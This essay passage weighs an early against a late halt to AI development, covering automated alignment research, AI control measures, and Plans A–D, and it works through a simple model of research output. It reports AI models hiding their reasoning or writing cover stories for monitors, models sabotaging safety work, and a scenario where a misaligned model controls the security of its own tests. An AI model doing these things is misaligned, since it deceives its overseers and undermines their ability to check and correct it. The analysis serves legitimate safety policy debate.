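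Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose that ten studies find a model safe, and that each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same test, so that they are either all right or all wrong, it is one in ten. Copies of one AI system share their weights and training, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of ten human teams. A thousand favorable results from the same agents may therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent results.

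In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. In alignment research, the decisive experiment might be releasing the system, and by then it could be too late to correct anything. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems will have to learn to do the fuzzy tasks reliably. They see two main approaches, neither of which works well enough yet: training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, and breaking hard judgments into parts that people can check.

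The exit conditions differ in how much they depend on such judgments. The open letter's six-month minimum would expire whether or not research had produced any results. Independent outside experts would need to approve its safety protocols. They could use AI-produced evidence, but they would need the skill and access to repeat the important experiments.

PauseAI's strictest condition, provable safety, would in one respect best suit research done by AI, because a computer can check a formal proof however strange the system that wrote it. But people would still have to decide whether the theorem captures what they mean by "safe", and that is a fuzzy task. PauseAI's other condition, democratic control, is a political decision that no alignment result can replace.

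The October 2025 statement and MIRI's report both require a scientific consensus. AI-produced results from small experiments could contribute to one fairly easily. Another laboratory could retrain all 1,601 variants in a couple of days and compare the scores, preferably with new tests and a different company's models as reviewers. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with their own, though they expect this to become harder. But scientists would still have to judge what success with small models and ten known failures implies for a superintelligence, which replication can't settle. MIRI also suggests requiring a record of success over several years, which faster research can't shorten. The statement's other condition, public support, depends on whether people trust the scientists.

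OpenBrain's researchers check the results themselves, but they become unable to do so before the company stops building. Bowkis and colleagues criticize a very similar plan, in which each generation of AI supplies the evidence that the next is safe. If an unreliable model were approved by mistake, it would be in charge of the next assessment.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to accept the evidence before they changed the agreement. *AI 2027* describes how such evidence could mislead a government. American diplomats suspect that the Chinese model DeepCent-2 is misaligned and offer tests designed by their own AI. China has older models build and run the tests in its own data centers, and the tests wrongly indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centers. Two real governments would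 have to agree beforehand on who builds and runs the tests, and prevent the model being tested from accessing the computers used for them.

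## Choosing whether to stop before or after AI can help with alignment

A halt in 2023 would have left alignment researchers with GPT-4, which could write a short function, while a halt today would leave them with agents that can run hundreds of experiments with little supervision. Waiting longer would probably give them better help, but would also bring AI closer to the point where people could no longer control it. MIRI wants to stop well short of that point. Others also take the risk of extinction seriously but want to stop only once AI can do much of the alignment research, as *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes.

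### The case for stopping early

Because nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, Scher and colleagues would rather stop too soon than too late. Governments that stopped too soon could raise the limit later, but those that stopped too late might get no chance to correct the mistake.

A late halt would also be harder to enforce. Once companies have models that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI development, inspectors have to control how those models are used as well as what companies train. A delay also allows more chips to be made and spread to more places, and gives governments more time to build secret data centers. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought large secret data centers probably didn't exist yet.

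Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". One reason is that the first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and building better ones would increase the risk of losing control. The other is that either the systems must already be aligned, or people must be able to get useful work out of misaligned ones, which is the aim of a research field called AI control. They think both conditions are unlikely to be met, and they doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

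*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes the same complaint more bluntly. It argues that companies that plan to have AI solve alignment are admitting they don't expect to solve it themselves. They don't know how hard the problem is, and they would be relying on a method nobody has ever used.

Lermen (2025), in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, examines the plan to use AI to help align more capable AI, which OpenAI called Superalignment. Among other things, the plan would require AI to improve slowly enough to leave time for this work between human-level and far superhuman systems. Lermen was responding to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects such a period, but even in MacAskill's slow scenario it lasts only months to years.

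AI systems would also have to become good at alignment research early enough. Lermen expects them to become good at making AI more capable first, because that work is easier to specify and check. For example, AI has already improved chip designs and matrix multiplication. There is also no agreement on what automated alignment researchers would do. They could work on interpretability, but discovering that a model is planning a takeover doesn't show how to build one without such plans.

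Lermen compares alignment to an excavation. If the ground is all sand, enough workers with shovels will get through it, but if there is bedrock underneath, any number of human-level workers will get stuck. Lermen suspects there is bedrock under the sand. Even if there were a period when AI could help with alignment, most companies would probably spend it making their models more capable.

### The case for stopping late

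The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are good enough to radically improve safety work but have no realistic way to overpower humanity. Precautions such as better computer security would enlarge the sweet spot by making it harder for AI systems to take over. Carlsmith argues that if people can restrain AI development only for a limited time, they should do so in the sweet spot, because earlier systems would be less help with safety work and later ones could overpower humanity.

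Carlsmith also considers uses of AI beyond alignment research. AI systems could fix security flaws, watch for other AI systems acting on their own, or invent ways to monitor chips under a treaty. AI might help governments verify an agreement before it can help much with alignment.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, sorts the options by how much political will they need. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months and hurriedly hands the work over to AI. In Plan D, there is no such lead, and the work falls to a small team inside a company, with limited computing power.

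The AI Futures Project argues against a long early halt mainly because agreements break down. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Secret projects also limit how long a halt can last. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of AI chips, and that a government using the remaining 1.5 percent would need somewhat more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. And because training gets cheaper, secret projects would eventually become too small to find. If a halt can therefore last only ten or twenty years, how much research people get done each year matters a great deal.

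Stronger models also give researchers better evidence about which alignment methods keep working as models become more capable. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4, for example, how a model behaves when it can recognize that it is being tested.

Governments also might not agree to an early halt. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks people judge the chances of agreement too much by the present political climate, which could change as AI disrupts more lives and evidence of danger accumulates. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But countries rarely make such efforts before they can see the threat. In Plan A, governments act only after several alarming advances.

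### Whether anyone could stop in the sweet spot

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, admits that the sweet spot may not exist. AI might become dangerous before it becomes very useful, or companies might pass through the useful range too quickly to benefit from it. People might also be unable to get good safety work out of systems capable of it, because they can't tell good work from bad or because the systems sabotage it.

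*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives a different reason for skepticism. AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so there may be no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research by itself and the widespread use of powerful agents. A company that planned to stop in the gap might never notice one. The post also questions whether alignment depends on one brilliant idea from an AI scientist. It predicts that safety will come from many imperfect layers of defense, some of which people can build only after a system is in use.

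The assumption that the world can sustain only a limited amount of restraint is also open to doubt, as Carlsmith says. An early halt might make a later one easier, because governments would already have inspectors, a coalition and some practice. A company that races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment also gives people good reason to wonder whether it will.

Advocates of a late halt mostly rely on control to address the problem of trust. Under Plan A, the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor each other's work. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so control depends on stopping at about the level of top human experts.

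According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought as of early 2024 that people should make humans smarter before trying to solve alignment, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers. That would take a long time, so it requires a lasting halt.

### How long a halt could last

Carlsmith calculates how quickly a cheater could catch up with a country that had paused. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow this progress because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold a halt for at least a few years but doubts it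 could do so for decades.

This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues also considered going further and having governments scrap existing AI chips and the factories that make them. They write that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they admit that their agreement may fail.

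Governments may also be less tempted to cheat than many people assume. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent chance of extinction, and one whose rival builds it first faces 60 percent. If both go slowly, the chance is 10 percent. A country whose rival is racing has a reason to race too. But if the rival slows down, racing would add 40 percentage points to the country's risk of extinction, so it might well prefer to go slowly too. Both governments have to believe these numbers, though, and one that doesn't take the danger seriously would race regardless.

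An early halt is simpler to run in one respect, because inspectors can tell everyone to stop without learning how the best models work. Under a late halt, someone has to decide which research may continue and when a stronger model is safe enough to build. Carlsmith thinks an international body would need to see companies' most valuable secrets to make those decisions. American officials would expect Chinese members of that body to pass the secrets on, and any that leaked would speed up illegal projects. Carlsmith allows that stopping everything might be the only workable rule at first, although a halt without a plan for allowing safe projects seems less likely to win support.

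Human researchers may need a lot of time if they get little help from AI. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the field is 10 to 20 percent done, which would leave four to nine times as much work as people have done so far. It also expresses discomfort with letting AI align itself unsupervised, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining some extra time.

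### The costs of any long pause

Some critics oppose pausing at either point. Nora Belrose warns of a sudden jump in capability after a halt ends, when developers apply years of better hardware all at once. This concern grows with the length of the halt, so it counts more against a ten-year early halt than a one-year late one.

Long halts also delay any benefits of safe superintelligence. Carlsmith describes an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives. On those assumptions, the longest worthwhile delay is about a few years, and it should come once people have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other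 than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Even if superintelligence eliminated both, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects that to be easy in the first few years and much less certain after decades.

Carlsmith worries more about how a halt could shift power. Enforcing a worldwide halt might lead governments to merge AI development into a single project, or lead one country to impose the rules through military superiority. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian rivals. These dangers don't clearly make an early halt better or worse than a late one. They would have to be controlled for longer during an early halt, but a government would control far more powerful AI systems during a late one.

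### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation helps to find out what the disagreement depends on. One unit of useful work here is what human alignment researchers would achieve in a year without AI:

useful work = years of halt × research multiplier × share of results that people can trust

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose an early halt lasts ten years, AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, and people can fully check the results. Suppose a late halt lasts one year and AI makes research 20 times as fast, like Safer-1 in *AI 2027*, but people can trust only half of the results.

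Early halt: 10 × 1.5 × 1 = 15

Late halt: 1 × 20 × 0.5 = 10

The early halt produces more. To match it, the late halt would have to last a year and a half:

15 ÷ (20 × 0.5) = 1.5 years

But a late halt produces almost seven times as much as an early halt of the same length. The next table applies the same numbers to Greenblatt's plans, treating the time available for safety work under each plan as a late halt.

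| Plan | Length of late halt | Useful work | Early halt that would produce as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 100 | 67 years |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 | 7 to 20 years |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 1.7 to 7.5 | 1 to 5 years |

A company in Plan C would get at most half as much work done as researchers in the ten-year early halt. But a company acting alone couldn't keep the world paused for ten years. If it used its nine months early instead of late, it would gain only about one unit. In this comparison, the early halt yields more work only if governments would keep it in place several times longer than a late one.

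Halts may not last as long as planned. Suppose any halt has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, and only completed years count. A planned ten-year halt then lasts 5.9 years on average and produces an average of 8.8 units, compared with 9 for the one-year late halt.

The remaining inputs matter just as much:

| Change to the original example | Early halt | One-year late halt | Late halt needed to match |
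|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 1.5 years |
| Early halt lasts only 3 years | 4.5 | 10 | 5 months |
| Late multiplier is 70 | 15 | 35 | 5 months |
| Late multiplier is 3, and people can trust everything | 15 | 3 | 5 years |
| People can trust only a tenth of the late results | 15 | 2 | 7.5 years |

The multiplier of 3 comes from a reader of Lermen's post, who thought the best argument against the plan was the labor needed to check AI systems' research. These systems are good at producing research that looks right but isn't, so skilled people have to spend a long time checking each result, both to train the systems and to use their work. The reader guessed that AI would speed up alignment research at most threefold, and might slow it down if mistakes got past the checkers. Another reader replied that AI could also speed up checking, for example with probes that detect when a model is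 making things up.

In the table, a year of AI help is worth between 2 and 35 units. Most people would give a narrower range for the length of an early halt, so the choice of when to stop depends mainly on how many trustworthy results AI can produce in a year. A high multiplier alone doesn't settle that choice. The estimate of 1.7 for current AI is for progress in improving models, where a computer can often score the result, and the figure for alignment research could be much lower.

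The formula also overstates the value of unreliable research. Multiplying by 0.5 assumes that people can find the bad half and throw it away. If they can't, and a safety case needs five results that each have an even chance of being right, all five will be right only about 3 percent of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

### Adding the risk of waiting

To reach the later stopping point, companies have to build more capable models, and something could go badly wrong on the way. For example, they might lose control of a model or fail to stop as planned. Let *p* be the chance of such a disaster.

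The easiest correction is to multiply the late halt's work by 1 − *p*. A two-year late halt produces 20 units, so it would match the early halt's 15 if *p* was 25 percent:

20 × (1 − 0.25) = 15

The one-year halt in the original example produces less than the early halt even at no risk. But this correction treats a catastrophe as a loss of research time, which is far too mild. It is better to compare the chances that things end well. Suppose that 15 units of work would be enough to solve alignment with a probability of 50 percent, and 20 units with a probability of 60 percent. The two-year late halt is then the better choice only if

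(1 − *p*) × 60% > 50%

which means that *p* must be below about 17 percent.

The acceptable risk depends on how hard alignment is:

| How hard alignment is | 15 units are enough | 20 units are enough | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 95% | 97% | 2% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| Very hard | 5% | 10% | 50% |

If alignment is fairly easy, an early halt is almost certain to succeed, so there is little reason to risk stopping later. If alignment is very hard, the extra work doubles a low chance of success, and people might reasonably accept a lot of risk for that. MIRI's position seems at first to conflict with this reasoning, because MIRI thinks alignment is very hard but wants to stop early.

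MIRI's position makes sense if AI can't help much with a hard problem. If there is bedrock under Lermen's sand, more research by human-level AI would leave the chance of success near 5 percent, and almost no extra risk would be worth taking. MIRI also plans for a halt much longer than ten years and thinks the risk of continuing is high. Evidence that AI can solve the hard parts of alignment would be more likely to change MIRI's mind than arguments that the problem is easier than MIRI believes.

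At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year early halt would add about 1 percentage point of risk from other catastrophes, which is small compared with most of the figures above. A larger problem is that the halt may end before anyone has solved alignment. Companies would then build the same dangerous models they would have built without it, unless alignment research had made those models safer by then.

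AI development could also stop more than once. Carlsmith thinks picturing one big pause is misleading. He would prefer rules that apply at every new level of capability and let developers continue only when they can meet the safety standard for the next level. Choosing a single date would then matter less, but someone would still have to judge at each step whether the next model was safe enough.

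### Two reports from late 2026

METR's October review of Anthropic's safety claims bears on whether today's models are in the sweet spot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July, including one more capable overall than any it had released. It concludes that the models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had missed. If they did, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

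Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

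Someone who favors a late halt can point out that in July, one of the leading companies had very useful models that probably couldn't do catastrophic harm, which is close to what Carlsmith means by the sweet spot. But the review doesn't support going much further, because safety that comes from limited ability disappears as the models improve. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

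MIRI's supporters can cite the review as evidence that even a leading company can't demonstrate that its models are aligned, but not as evidence that those models were about to cause a disaster. The review is also weaker evidence than METR's later work with private data. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

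A month later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and said researchers had found no technical solution. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

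The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This is a problem for a late halt, because Plan A and the *AI 2027* slowdown both rely on people or weaker models reading stronger models' reasoning. In the simple model, hidden reasoning would lower the share of results that people can trust just as the multiplier rises.

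The article does not prove that the time for a late halt has passed. Its sources are anonymous and it contains no test results. The employees doubted that the models were safe to release, but that does not mean they doubted that researchers could use them under tight restrictions. According to Mills, the internal models had also not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field.

The events of autumn 2026 are fairly encouraging for those who think political will depends on visible danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. Several researchers and industry leaders had also come to favor slowing AI development soon. All this happened before any catastrophe, as the argument for a late halt requires. But slowing some training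 is much less than a halt, and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

In the article, Cotra also warns that the right moment to stop may be hard to identify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. MIRI gave the same reason for stopping early, at a time when models were much weaker.

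One option under debate inside the companies is to keep the strongest models for internal use. The companies could still use the models for alignment research, but they could also use them to build stronger ones, so this would not be a halt. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the first large training run of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

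MIRI's draft does not restrict existing models, on the assumption that none of them can do much of the work of AI research. METR's findings about Anthropic's July models cast doubt on that assumption. A government that banned large training runs this month would also have to decide who may use existing unreleased models, and for what purposes.
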